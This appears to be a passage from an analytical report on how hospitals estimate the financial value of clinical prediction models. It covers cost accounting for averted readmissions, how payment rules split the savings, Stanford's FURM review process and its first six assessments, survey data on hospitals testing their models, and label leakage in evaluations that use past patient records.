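The Los Angeles simulation and the readmission nurse's budget both use the full average cost of a readmission, about $14,500, as the saving from preventing one. Much of that cost remains when one patient stays at home, because the hospital still pays for the building, the equipment and most of the staff. The hospital may also lose the payment for the readmission, in which case the insurer gains from a model that the hospital bought.

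### Why average cost overstates the saving

Variable costs, such as drugs and dressings, change with the number of patients, while fixed costs, such as buildings, don't in the short term. In *Distribution of variable vs fixed costs of hospital care*, Roberts, Frutos and colleagues (1999) found that a large public teaching hospital in Chicago spent $429.2 million in 1993, of which 84% was fixed and 16% variable. They counted all salaries as fixed, including those of bedside nurses. If 16% of a readmission's cost is variable, averting one that costs $14,500 saves about $2,300.

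Accounting methods can make a projected saving look like real money. *Capacity Planning for Small Hospitals and Departments* (2026) uses the example of a hospital with $10 million of fixed costs, 10,000 admissions and 50,000 bed-days a year. If its accountants spread the fixed costs over bed-days, they assign $200 to each one. Shortening every stay by a day then appears to save $2 million, but the hospital still has to pay the $10 million.

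The days that a hospital can most easily cut are the ones that cost the least. *Length of stay has minimal impact on the cost of hospital admission* (Taheri et al., 2000) examined 12,365 stays of at least four days at the University of Michigan. The last full day cost $420 on average, or 2.4% of the $17,734 total. For four-day stays, the last full day was 6.8% of the total cost, but a projection that values every day equally would count it as 25%.

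Patients need most of their care early in a stay. In the Michigan trauma centre, the median variable cost was $1,246 on the first day and $304 on the day of discharge. A model that prevents an admission saves more per day than one that shortens a stay, because it also avoids the expensive first days. Variable costs were 42% of the average trauma patient's total cost, compared with 16% in Chicago, but the Chicago figure covers a whole hospital, including clinics, and hospitals differ in what they classify as variable.

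*The Savings Illusion* (Rauh, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2011) asks why years of quality improvement have had no measurable effect on costs. Its answer, as summarised in AJMC's *Does Quality Improvement Save Money?* (2011), divides costs into four layers. Hospitals save on supplies and medication immediately. They save on nursing and therapy hours only if patient numbers fall enough to cut shifts or close a unit. The third layer (operating rooms and doctors' salaries) and the fourth (billing departments and mortgages) barely change. If a doctor orders one fewer scan, according to The Incidental Economist's *The illusion of cost savings from quality improvements*, the hospital still has to pay for the machine and cannot easily move the technician to other work.

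### Reworking the Los Angeles figure

For the laboratory model and a clinician working only on Mondays, Mišić and colleagues projected a gross saving of $374,590 on readmissions. Subtracting $72,600 for the clinician's pay leaves a net saving of about $302,000. If only 16% of the readmission cost is avoidable, the gross saving falls to about $60,000, and the net saving becomes a loss of about $13,000. The table repeats the calculation for the three schedules and four avoidable shares, assuming in each case that the clinician prevents 10% of readmissions.

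| Share of readmission cost avoided | Mondays only | Two days | Five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as published) | $302,000 | $469,000 | $524,000 |
| 80% | $227,000 | $346,000 | $328,000 |
| 42% (Michigan trauma patients) | $85,000 | $113,000 | −$43,000 |
| 16% (Chicago) | −$13,000 | −$47,000 | −$297,000 |

The best schedule changes as well. The five-day service has the highest net saving only if nearly the whole cost of a readmission disappears. At 80% or 42% the two-day service is better, and at 16% the hospital should hire nobody. The share at which the service breaks even is:

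**break-even avoidable share = clinician's pay / gross saving**

This is 19% for Mondays only, 24% for two days and 46% for five.

The 16% comes from a different kind of hospital a quarter-century earlier, so it can be used to test the projection but not as an estimate for UCLA. Mišić and colleagues note that their national averages are not specific to surgical patients and that a particular hospital's costs could differ significantly.

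The clinician's $72,600 in pay is new spending if the hospital hires someone. If it reassigns a nurse it already employs, it spends nothing extra but loses the work that nurse did before. A projection is inconsistent if it counts ward nurses' saved time as money but treats the reassigned nurse's time as free.

Other readmission models depend on the same assumption. *A machine learning model to predict the risk of 30-day readmissions* describes choosing heart failure patients for home monitoring, which costs $1,500 per patient, and assumes that monitoring prevents half of the readmissions. It counts each prevented readmission as a saving of $9,655, so monitoring pays for itself when more than 31% of the flagged patients would have returned. If only 42% of that $9,655 is avoidable, the threshold rises to 74%. If only 16% is avoidable, monitoring a patient who is certain to return saves an average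 of $772, so the program would lose money even with a perfect model.

Programmes that hospitals have run to prevent readmissions also show mixed results. In a review of 50 studies summarised by the American Hospital Association (2017), such programmes saved health systems a net $972 per heart failure patient but lost $169 per patient in other groups. Even among the 24 heart failure studies, five found a net loss, according to HFMA's *Cost Reduction*.

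### How long do fixed costs stay fixed?

The main objection to treating hospital costs as fixed is that managers can cut most of these costs if they have time. In *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2015), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, criticises Roberts and colleagues for assuming that all labour costs are fixed. It adds that hospital managers have a strong incentive to believe this, because the alternative is layoffs.

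MedPAC compared how costs changed between 2011 and 2012 in two groups of hospitals, one where discharges fell by 16% on average and one where they rose by 20%. If all costs had been fixed, cost per discharge would have risen far faster in the group that lost patients. The difference in growth was only 3.6 percentage points, which implies that about 10% of costs were fixed over a year. A comparison of total revenue and total costs gave about 30%. MedPAC considers 20% a reasonable approximation, but puts the share at about 50% for small hospitals, which may have only one pharmacist or one nurse on the night shift.

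At MedPAC's 20%, the Monday service in Los Angeles keeps a net saving of $227,000. At the Chicago hospital's 84%, it loses money. The two percentages measure different things. Chicago's is based on the costs that stop when a single patient stays away, and MedPAC's on the costs managers can cut within a year after losing a sixth of their patients. The Monday clinician is expected to prevent 26 readmissions in 847 days. At five days each, that frees 130 bed-days, or about a seventh of one bed, which is too little for a manager to cut a nursing shift.

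*Why Reducing Low-Value Care Fails to Bend the Cost Curve* (2023) calls costs like nursing hours semi-variable because they fall only once care is reduced by some minimum amount. Several small projects could reach that minimum together, and a growing hospital could save by hiring fewer people, without laying anyone off. But the hospital staff interviewed for *Stakeholders' perspectives on capturing societal cost savings from a quality improvement initiative* (2024) expected colleagues to fill the freed time with other useful work before the hospital could close even one bed. That work may benefit patients, but it does not lower the budget.

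### What is a freed bed worth?

Rauh and colleagues argue that fewer readmissions and shorter stays "generally create capacity to treat additional patients". The hospital's financial gain from that capacity is the contribution margin of the patients who use it, which is the payment for their care minus the variable cost of providing it.

Suppose an insurer pays the nurse's hospital $14,500 for a readmission, which equals the average cost of one, and 40% of that cost is variable. The variable cost is $5,800 and the contribution margin is $8,700. The nurse averts 27 readmissions a year, which frees 135 bed-days if each would have lasted five days. If the hospital has a waiting list and admits 27 similar patients instead, those patients bring in about $235,000 in contribution margin.

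However, the hospital would have earned the same margin on the readmissions, so it has only replaced one group of paying patients with another. It treats 27 more people who need care, but its finances do not improve. They would improve if the new patients brought in a higher margin than the old ones, or if nobody would have paid for the readmissions. In the second case, the hospital saves $5,800 in variable costs per readmission and earns $8,700 on the new patient, a total of $14,500. Counting the full average cost as a gain is therefore correct for an unpaid readmission in a full hospital.

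Many hospitals are not full. In MedPAC's 2012 data, only 85 of 2,187 hospitals averaged above 80% occupancy. A freed bed is worth most in crowded winter weeks and nothing on quiet weekends, but average occupancy doesn't show this variation. A workflow simulation already replays patients by date, so it could count the freed bed-days that fell on days when the hospital was full.

### How payment rules divide the saving

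Under fee for service, an insurer pays for each service or each day in hospital. Under a fixed payment per admission, which Medicare uses for most hospital stays, the amount depends mainly on the diagnosis, not the length of the stay. Under capitation, the hospital or its parent organisation receives a fixed sum for each member, whether or not the member needs care.

The next table applies these rules to the $14,500 readmission, assuming the bed stays empty. Under fee for service, the insurer pays $2,900 for each of the five days. The variable cost of the last day is $500.

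| Payment rule | One day less: hospital | One day less: insurer | Readmission averted: hospital | Readmission averted: insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for service, by the day | −$2,400 | +$2,900 | −$8,700 | +$14,500 |
| Fixed payment per admission | +$500 | $0 | −$8,700 | +$14,500 |
| Capitation | +$500 | $0 | +$5,800 | $0 |

In every row, the hospital's and the insurer's amounts add up to the variable cost, $500 for the day and $5,800 for the readmission. The payment rule determines only how that amount is split. Under the first two rules, averting the readmission saves the insurer $14,500 and costs the hospital $8,700, not counting what the hospital pays for the nurse or the software.

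In one Los Angeles programme, whether the hospital gained or lost money by avoiding bed-days depended on the patient's insurance. *Health Economic Analysis of an All-Virtual, At-Home Acute Care Model* (Spellberg, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports on 876 acutely ill patients whom a public hospital treated at home, with remote monitoring and daily virtual visits, instead of on a ward. This avoided 3,504 bed-days. After lost revenue and programme costs, the hospital gained $8,380 per Medicaid patient but lost $4,143 per Medicare patient and $25,999 per commercially insured patient, of whom there were only 11. About two-thirds of the Medicaid patients were under capitation, so the hospital lost no revenue when they stayed at home.

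The programme as a whole saved this hospital $5.6 million. Spellberg and colleagues calculate that with a payer mix typical of the United States, where commercial insurance covers 45% of hospital days, the programme would lose $11.2 million per 1,000 patients. Their estimate of the saving may be too high, because they value each avoided day at the average variable cost, $2,945, but 45% of the patients joined after admission, so the days they avoided were the later, cheaper ones.

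Spellberg and colleagues propose that insurers pay for the home programme, so that both sides gain. A typical hospital would need $13,198 for each Medicare or commercial patient to break even. The study puts the average hospital bill at $16,900 and assumes the programme cuts it by 75%, which would save the insurer about $12,700, slightly less than the payment. Payers still come out ahead in the study because it counts patients' lost wages and out-of-pocket costs as payers' costs.

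Health systems have complained for years that improving care can reduce their revenue. In testimony to a Senate committee, *Improving Quality, Lowering Costs*, Poulsen (2011) described how Intermountain, a hospital group in Utah and Idaho, cut its sepsis death rate to under 5%, compared with roughly 40% nationally. Its hospitals and doctors lost more than $10 million a year in revenue as a result. Their margin fell by less because costs fell too, and Intermountain also owns an insurer that would have kept part of the saving. A hospital that projects the value of a sepsis model should expect its own revenue to fall as well.

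The organisation that does the work can also gain much less than the payer. *Financial and Work-flow Benefits of Reducing Avoidable Hospitalizations of Nursing Home Residents* covers 11 homes that sent fewer residents to hospital. Over five years, payers saved more than $31 million, while the homes recovered about $2.7 million from beds that would otherwise have been empty.

*The Case for Capitation*, by two Intermountain executives, correctly argues that capitation would let providers keep what they save. But a hospital under capitation also saves money when it withholds care that a patient needs, so a projection for such a hospital has to show that patients do at least as well as before.

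### The American readmission penalty

Since 2013, Medicare has penalised hospitals with too many readmissions after certain conditions, including heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* describes the penalty as a percentage cut in Medicare's payments for all inpatient care. A few extra readmissions for heart failure can therefore reduce the payment for every Medicare inpatient, including those with broken hips. According to HFMA, the average penalty in fiscal 2017 was $205,000 per hospital.

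A lower readmission penalty can turn the hospital's loss from an avoided readmission into a gain. *A Reduction in Readmissions Would Result in Net Savings for Most Hospitals* (2018) estimates that avoiding one readmission saves an average hospital with excess readmissions $10,000 to $58,000 a year in penalties, after programme costs. Even the low end slightly exceeds the $8,700 of lost margin in the table.

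Averting a readmission can reduce a hospital's Medicare penalty by $10,000 to $58,000, but the hospital cannot multiply that figure by every readmission a model averts. Four to 21 averted readmissions would eliminate the average penalty, and further ones would save nothing more in penalties. Readmissions after conditions that Medicare does not track do not affect the penalty, nor do readmissions of patients with other insurance. The financial case is also weaker for hospitals with few excess readmissions.

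Hospitals seem to respond to Medicare's readmission penalty. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020) followed 2,823 hospitals from 2016 to 2019 in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. Excess readmissions fell most where the incentive was largest and rose where there was none. Part of this may be chance, since hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad period and get worse after an unusually good one.

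### Profit without benefit to patients

A model can also make money without helping patients. In Stanford's PAD projection, Callahan and colleagues note that a large share of the margin comes from ankle-brachial tests on patients who turn out not to have the disease, and warn that this may attract scrutiny from payers. The same report lists avoiding an unnecessary test as a benefit when it values outcomes for the simulation, even though such tests add to the projected margin.

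The hospital's margins matter when it chooses a threshold for testing. Suppose, for illustration, that each test earns the hospital a $100 margin and each newly found case earns another $300 from later care. Suppose also that a needless test does a quarter as much harm as finding a case does good.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged and tested | 1,000 | 2,000 |
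| Patients found to have PAD | 300 | 400 |
| Margin from patients with PAD | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| Margin from patients without PAD | $70,000 | $160,000 |
| Total margin | $190,000 | $320,000 |
| True positives minus weighted false positives | 125 | 0 |

The lower threshold raises the margin by 68% and removes all the benefit to patients. Someone who saw only the total margin would choose that threshold. The extra margin is also fragile, because half of the total would be lost if an insurer stopped paying for the needless tests.

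Stanford's tool for improving documentation and coding could bring the hospital more money for the same care. Medicare multiplies a base rate by a weight that depends on the patient's recorded diagnoses, so a more complete record can bring a higher payment. The tool would affect about 35,000 patients a year, the most of any project that Callahan and colleagues describe, and they warn that it could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. If it added $1,500 to the bill for one admission in 20, the hospital would receive about $2.6 million more a year, all of it from insurers and patients. A patient whose plan charges 20% of the bill would owe another $300.

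Such billing can be legitimate. If doctors had been leaving out real complications, the hospital was underpaid for treating sicker patients, and a fuller record may help the next doctor. But the gain is a transfer from payers to the hospital, and a projection should not present it as an efficiency saving. *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (Estiri, 2026), a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, argues that health care has put too much of its AI investment into administrative efficiency and too little into patients' outcomes. A hospital that ranks projects by margin alone will tend to invest the same way.

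### What should a projection report?

Stanford's summary put its warning about false positives under a heading for additional context, and another team might easily have left it out. Separate lines for the margin from false positives and the change in patients' own bills would make the warning hard to miss.

An estimate should also list savings separately by what happens to them. Buying fewer supplies saves cash. Freed staff hours become cash only if a manager agrees to reduce a budget by a certain date, and freed bed-days become income only if other patients fill them. The estimate should show payments gained and lost for each type of insurer.

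This layout completely changes the result for the readmission nurse. The table assumes that insurers would have paid for 20 of the 27 averted readmissions, the hospital would have received nothing extra for the other seven, and the beds stay empty. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Hospital | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Variable costs avoided, 27 readmissions | +157 | |
| Payments for 20 readmissions | −290 | +290 |
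| Nurse | −120 | |
| Software | −100 | |
| Total | −353 | +290 |

The hospital loses $353,000 a year, whereas the first estimate was a gain of $170,000. If the hospital is full and 27 similar paying patients take the beds, it loses about $118,000. If the programme also eliminated an average readmission penalty, the hospital would gain about $86,000, but many of the 27 patients would probably not count towards the penalty.

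When the hospital has empty beds and faces no penalty, it and the insurers together lose about $63,000 a year, or $2,300 for each averted readmission. That may be a fair price for sparing a patient five days in hospital. To cover the hospital's whole loss, the insurers would have to pay it more than they save, so someone would have to decide that the patients' benefit is worth the difference.

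## How do hospitals decide with these estimates?

When a hospital decides whether to go ahead with a project like the readmission nurse's, other departments usually want the same money and programmers. Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, has published an unusually full account of how it makes these decisions, including the results of its first six reviews.

### Three stages and a committee

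Stanford calls its review a FURM assessment, for "fair, useful, and reliable" AI models. According to Callahan and colleagues, the people who want the model are usually clinicians, the researchers who built it or a company selling it. A coordinator from the hospital's data science team runs the review and compiles the report. Clinicians, financial analysts, ethicists, IT staff and other specialists each take charge of one component.

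The first stage, "What and Why", consists of a description of the problem and the workflow, a simulation of the benefit, a financial projection and an ethical review. The model does not have to exist yet. The team chooses a unit of benefit to suit the project, such as days in hospital over the six months after discharge for a readmission model.

In the second stage, "How", the team works out whether Stanford's computers and staff can run the model. It also names a clinical representative, a budget owner and someone responsible for the software. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, told Becker's (*Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*) that the review is used to settle in advance whose budget will pay for renewing the licence.

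The third stage, "Impact", produces a plan for a silent deployment, a live launch (randomized if possible) and monitoring afterwards. The plan may set a minimum performance level below which Stanford retrains the model.

A Stanford lab called HEAL-AI does the ethical review. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the review takes 30 days and includes interviews with eight to ten people, among them the tool's proposers, its intended users and patients. A standing panel of patients also discusses how to balance false positives against false negatives, which gives patients some say in the harm-to-benefit ratio behind every threshold.

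The first-stage report goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, a group of leaders from the health system and the medical school. They meet monthly to review reports and recommend which projects should advance and receive computing, technical staff and money. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that top executives sit on the governance committees instead of delegating the work.

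The data science team aims to launch three to five projects a year, but it can finish only one stage of one assessment a month. If one proposal in three advances, as happened with the first six, each launch requires three first-stage reviews, one second-stage review and one third-stage review. Those reviews take five months, so the team could launch 2.4 projects a year. To launch three, half the proposals would have to advance.

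### The first six assessments

| Project | Patients affected per year | Financial verdict | Advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral artery disease (PAD) | about 1,400 | Sustainable | Yes |
| Estimating coronary artery calcium from CT scans | about 5,800 | Sustainable | No |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs external support | No |
| Screening for heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs external support | No |
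| Improving documentation and coding | about 35,000 | Sustainable | Yes |
| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | about 2,700 | Needs external support | No |

The heart-attack project stopped because it would affect too few patients for its cost. If integration costs $200,000, the project would cost about $1,300 per patient affected in the first year, compared with about $6 for the documentation tool.

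The plan for cancer patients included hiring full-time nurses to contact people with breast cancer, lung cancer or lymphoma, a small share of Stanford's cancer patients. Callahan and colleagues say that including other cancers could change the conclusion. The problem is more with the plan than with the model, and the requesting team could fix it.

For sepsis, the financial projection compared the cost of missed cases, such as longer stays, with the benefit of the cases the model caught. Callahan and colleagues call the trade-off extreme and say the project would need outside funding. They based this on the performance data available at the time, so a more accurate model might pass the financial assessment.

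They give no reason for stopping the coronary calcium project, which estimates calcium deposits in the heart's arteries. It was financially sustainable and would have affected four times as many patients as PAD screening. The ethics reviewers had asked who would be responsible for following up the scores, which may be why the project was stopped.

According to Callahan and colleagues, the committee tends to favor projects that should benefit many patients, be financially sustainable even if they don't make a profit, and raise only ethical problems that Stanford can monitor or fix by changing the workflow. PAD screening, for example, advanced despite an ethical concern. The project aimed partly to find more missed cases among patients who are not white or not male, but Stanford's data suggested that most of the patients screened would be white.

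The number of patients explains the decisions poorly, since PAD screening advanced ahead of two larger projects. The financial assessments explain more, because none of the three projects that needed external support advanced. Callahan and colleagues say, though, that a project does not have to pay for itself, and they describe the projection as a way to identify extra costs so that somebody can budget for them. Six cases are too few to know whether the committee would ever approve a project that loses money.

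The patient numbers also count everyone affected, including patients for whom the documentation tool may mean only a larger bill.

The published comparison gives each project's patient numbers, finances and ethical concerns, but not its simulated benefit. The reasons for stopping three of the projects also concern patient numbers and money. The simulations may have influenced the financial projections, but a reader can't tell whether any project advanced or stopped because of what a simulation predicted for patients.

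### What the process does not cover

Callahan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Six cases may not represent other kinds of project. The financial projections need data and analysts from the hospital's finance department, which may be harder to get at other hospitals. Only the simulation exists as software, so for everything else Stanford can share only playbooks and interview guides.

Stanford has also skipped parts of the process. When the team reviewed a tool that used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, it decided that a usefulness estimate and a financial projection were not needed and did only the ethical review. The tool went on to a pilot. This is hard to justify by the process's own standards, because such a tool also has running costs, and its benefit depends on whether it saves doctors time.

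*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, a 2026 paper on language models in public health, criticizes FURM for including no specific test of model performance in its final decision. A minimum for the whole estimate, such as a positive net value at the lowest plausible effect, would be more useful than a minimum AUROC. It would also let outsiders check whether the committee applies the same standard to every project. A minimum AUROC would be a poor test because, in the PAD simulation, the weakest model did about as well as the best when nurses worked from a ranked list.

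A smaller hospital may not have the staff for these assessments. In Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), the cardiologist Sneha Jain, who helped create FURM, describes work on a version of it for hospitals with smaller technology budgets.

### What has changed at Stanford since 2024?

Stanford does not appear to have published another table like the one for the first six projects, but it has described changes to the method.

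Stanford Health Care now sorts proposals to decide which ones need an assessment. Callahan and colleagues wrote that every proposed AI system needed a FURM assessment, and Stanford's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* still tells patients that every new tool gets one. But Shah told Becker's that software for transcribing Zoom meetings, for example, would not need one. The Responsible AI Lifecycle, a set of rules Stanford introduced in 2023, determines when an assessment is necessary. Some sorting was probably unavoidable because assessments proceeded at one stage a month.

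The financial method has also become more standardized. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built by Stanford's finance team that produces two projections, a cautious one for the first year and one for roughly the third year, when use has settled. The tool separates cost savings, time savings and revenue growth. Time savings count as "soft" because staff use the time for other work and payroll stays the same.

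Stanford uses this tool for ChatEHR, which applies language models to patients' records. Some of ChatEHR's automated tasks flag patients for action, as predictive models do, although language models are not predictive models in the usual sense. Stanford estimates a task's value when someone proposes it, during implementation and once it is in use. Shah and colleagues give an example for each stage.

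- **Proposed:** a task that would speed up transfers to Stanford's community hospital has an estimated value of $2.3 million to $3.2 million a year. Nearly all of this comes from freed beds and the new admissions that would fill them, and only about $75,000 from staff time.
- **During implementation:** a task that finds patients suitable for hospice care saves about 6,570 staff hours a year, or three full-time jobs. Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit and little chance of earning money from freed beds, so it found the value hard to quantify.
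- **In use:** a task that finds patients who can move to a unit for less severe cases supports 1,700 transfers a year. Stanford credits it with at least $2.4 million in extra revenue, or about $1,400 per transfer, and about $100,000 in staff time.

The first estimate is hard to interpret because a gain of five inpatient beds a day is given as 5,220 to 7,330 bed-days a year. Five beds free all year would be only 1,825 bed-days, worth about $800,000 at the same rate. The figures would agree if five patients transferred every day and each transfer freed three or four bed-days.

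The third estimate is the most reliable of the three because it uses observed numbers of transfers. But the $2.4 million is a gain only if other patients fill the beds and case managers, who previously reviewed about 120 charts a day by hand, would not have arranged the same transfers anyway.

Stanford also estimates the value of ChatEHR's chat window, where doctors type questions about a patient. About 100 people use it daily, asking three questions each. Assuming each question saves ten minutes, the time saved is worth $2.2 million a year at $120 an hour. If each question saved three minutes, it would be worth about $660,000, and in either case the hospital's payroll would stay the same.

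Sharp defines "hard" value more broadly than an accountant might, counting shorter stays, fewer readmissions and relief where demand far exceeds capacity, as well as revenue and savings. A hospital can reasonably value all of these, but some, such as fewer readmissions, can lower its income.

### The PAD model goes live

Stanford switched on its PAD model on 15 May 2025, according to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025). The model picks out primary care patients likely to have undiagnosed PAD. The clinic then asks them about symptoms, through the online patient portal or when they arrive for an appointment. Their doctor receives a notification only if they report symptoms, and can then refer them to the vascular clinic for an ankle-brachial test.

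Neither workflow in the published simulation included the question about symptoms. About half the people with PAD have no symptoms, so the question will probably exclude many patients whom the simulation counted as true positives. It should also prevent many tests on patients without PAD, and those tests supplied a large share of the projected margin. Unless Stanford has redone its estimates, they are for a different programme from the one it is running.

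Tsering's article appeared three weeks after the launch and gives no results. A trial of an AI screening tool for PAD may eventually provide some. It is led by Elsie Ross, whose earlier work Stanford's model builds on. According to UC San Diego, the main outcome is the rate of new PAD diagnoses, and the secondary outcomes include new prescriptions and referrals for supervised exercise. DecenTrialz's *Artificial intelligence for early detection of peripheral artery disease*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists Stanford Health Care as a site and gives planned dates of July 2026 to June 2028. More diagnoses would support one assumption in Stanford's projection, but the trial's listed outcomes do not include amputations or the hospital's margin.

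Stanford also has a more detailed system for monitoring models after launch, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond to a change and what that person should do. The plans cover technical faults, accuracy and continued benefit to patients and clinicians. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is expensive for hospitals with few resources, and that departments in a large organization often disagree about what counts as success.

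### How other hospitals choose and test models

Duke's health system has a review process called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Callahan and colleagues list it among earlier frameworks for choosing uses for AI, testing accuracy and safety, and monitoring results. They say Stanford added an ethical review before launch that looks for conflicting values, a financial analysis, and a simulation of the benefit when staff capacity is limited. By that account, Duke's framework would help a hospital judge whether a model is accurate and safe, but not whether it is worth its cost.

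University Hospitals in Cleveland is also sorting projects by risk. Its chief information officer told Becker's, in *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, that a more structured intake process would match oversight to each project's risk.

There are many more frameworks than published decisions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks for clinical AI and finds that few reports describe their use in practice. Stanford's six cases are therefore valuable despite their gaps.

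Some professional guidance now borrows from FURM. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a consensus statement, advises emergency departments to find the exact step in their workflow where a product's recommendation would appear, and to check whether staff could act on it given staffing, waiting times and other alerts. If a simulation exercise shows no meaningful gain, the department can drop the product before spending more time on it.

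The best evidence on ordinary hospitals comes from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey. In 2023, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic records, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that only 44% had tested for bias, and that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas tested less often than well-resourced ones.

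Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) use the same survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief, but report that 80% of hospitals tested for accuracy in 2023. In their data, 63% tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias, while others tested only a few models. The lower published figures probably leave out the hospitals that tested only a few.

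The brief's figures for 2024 are higher for accuracy and bias. They cover hospitals that use predictive models, which were 71% of all hospitals.

| Type of evaluation | Any models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% |

Only about 3% of these hospitals said they tested no models for accuracy, but another 15% did not know. The survey asks the person who knows most about the hospital's technology to answer, so "don't know" is a bad sign. About half of hospitals responded, and they reported on their own conduct, so the true rates of testing may be lower.

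Hospitals also seem to test models least in the areas where use is growing fastest. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. Among hospitals that use models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year. Models like the nurse's are used for outpatient follow-up.

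The brief covers accuracy, bias and monitoring, but not whether hospitals estimated what a model would achieve or cost. A hospital can count as having tested a model without checking whether it had enough nurses to act on the output. The accuracy figures also do not separate tests done before launch from later ones.

The number of tools to review is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that hospitals with at least one use had about nine of the 16 uses listed. At Stanford's pace, first-stage reviews of nine uses would take nine months. Most hospitals that use predictive models buy at least some of them, as 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records and 68% had models from other companies.

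### Do any rules require an estimate of value?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. It judges whether a product is safe and effective, not whether it is worth its price to a particular hospital. According to the blog Ethical Psychology, the FDA has signalled that it will loosen its oversight of some decision-support software, which leaves more responsibility with developers and hospitals.

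Even monitoring after launch is still partly a recommendation. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide it. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) explains that hospitals cannot rely on their usual safety reports because these depend largely on clinicians, patients and families noticing a problem, and the risks from AI are hard to detect that way.

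Guidance from industry and accreditors is voluntary. The *Responsible AI Guide* (2025) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes Stanford, covers a tool from planning to monitoring. The companion *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025) has an initial planning checkpoint, for which teams prepare documentation and summaries for executives to review. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI in September 2025 on topics such as governance, privacy, bias, monitoring and staff training. The main elements of that guidance do not include an estimate of a tool's financial or clinical value.

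*Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act classes medical AI systems as high-risk. The Act sets requirements for these systems' risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and accuracy, but does not require an estimate of their financial value. Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

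Britain comes closest to asking for an estimate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on value for money, asks for a budget impact analysis in its evidence standards for digital health technologies, including AI. It also asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis when the financial risk is high. The standards are guidance, not law, and the company selling the product normally supplies the analysis. An NHS hospital would still have to replace the company's assumptions about staffing and PPV with its own.

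## Do past records show how the model will perform on live patients?

A hospital that replaces a vendor's PPV with its own usually measures its own on past patients. Suppose the readmission nurse's PPV is 30% on past records but 24% on live patients. The nurse's calls then prevent 22 readmissions a year instead of 27, and the first estimate of the yearly gain falls from about $170,000 to $93,000.

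Past records can give the wrong PPV for several reasons, most of which make the model look better than it will be. Researchers have studied these errors most closely in models for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so a sepsis warning is most useful if it comes before doctors act.

### Information that arrives too late

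A past patient's record is complete, but staff are still adding to a live patient's record when the model makes its prediction. Leakage occurs when developers train or test a model on information that nobody will have at that point. Diagnosis codes are a common source of leakage, because hospitals finalise them only after the patient has gone home or died.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that also used much of the rest of the record. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because doctors record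 minor injuries mainly when a patient is in no danger.

Studies commonly make the mistake of predicting events during a hospital stay from that stay's diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the same hospital's public database. Of the 92 that predicted something that happened during the same stay, 37 used the stay's diagnosis codes, although the database's documentation warns against it. The researchers suspect that studies on private hospital data are no better, but could not test this.

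Time stamps in past records may not show when information became available. Hospitals mark some diagnoses as present on admission, but staff add that mark after they assign the codes. Nurses may also enter a blood pressure hours after taking it but record the time they took it. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the time at which the record system stored each item.

Where analysts end each patient's record can also cause leakage. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes studies that end a sepsis patient's record at the onset of sepsis but keep everyone else's until discharge. A model can then identify patients who never had sepsis from events typical of the last days in hospital, such as coming off a ventilator. It cannot do this on a live ward, where nobody knows yet how the stay will end.

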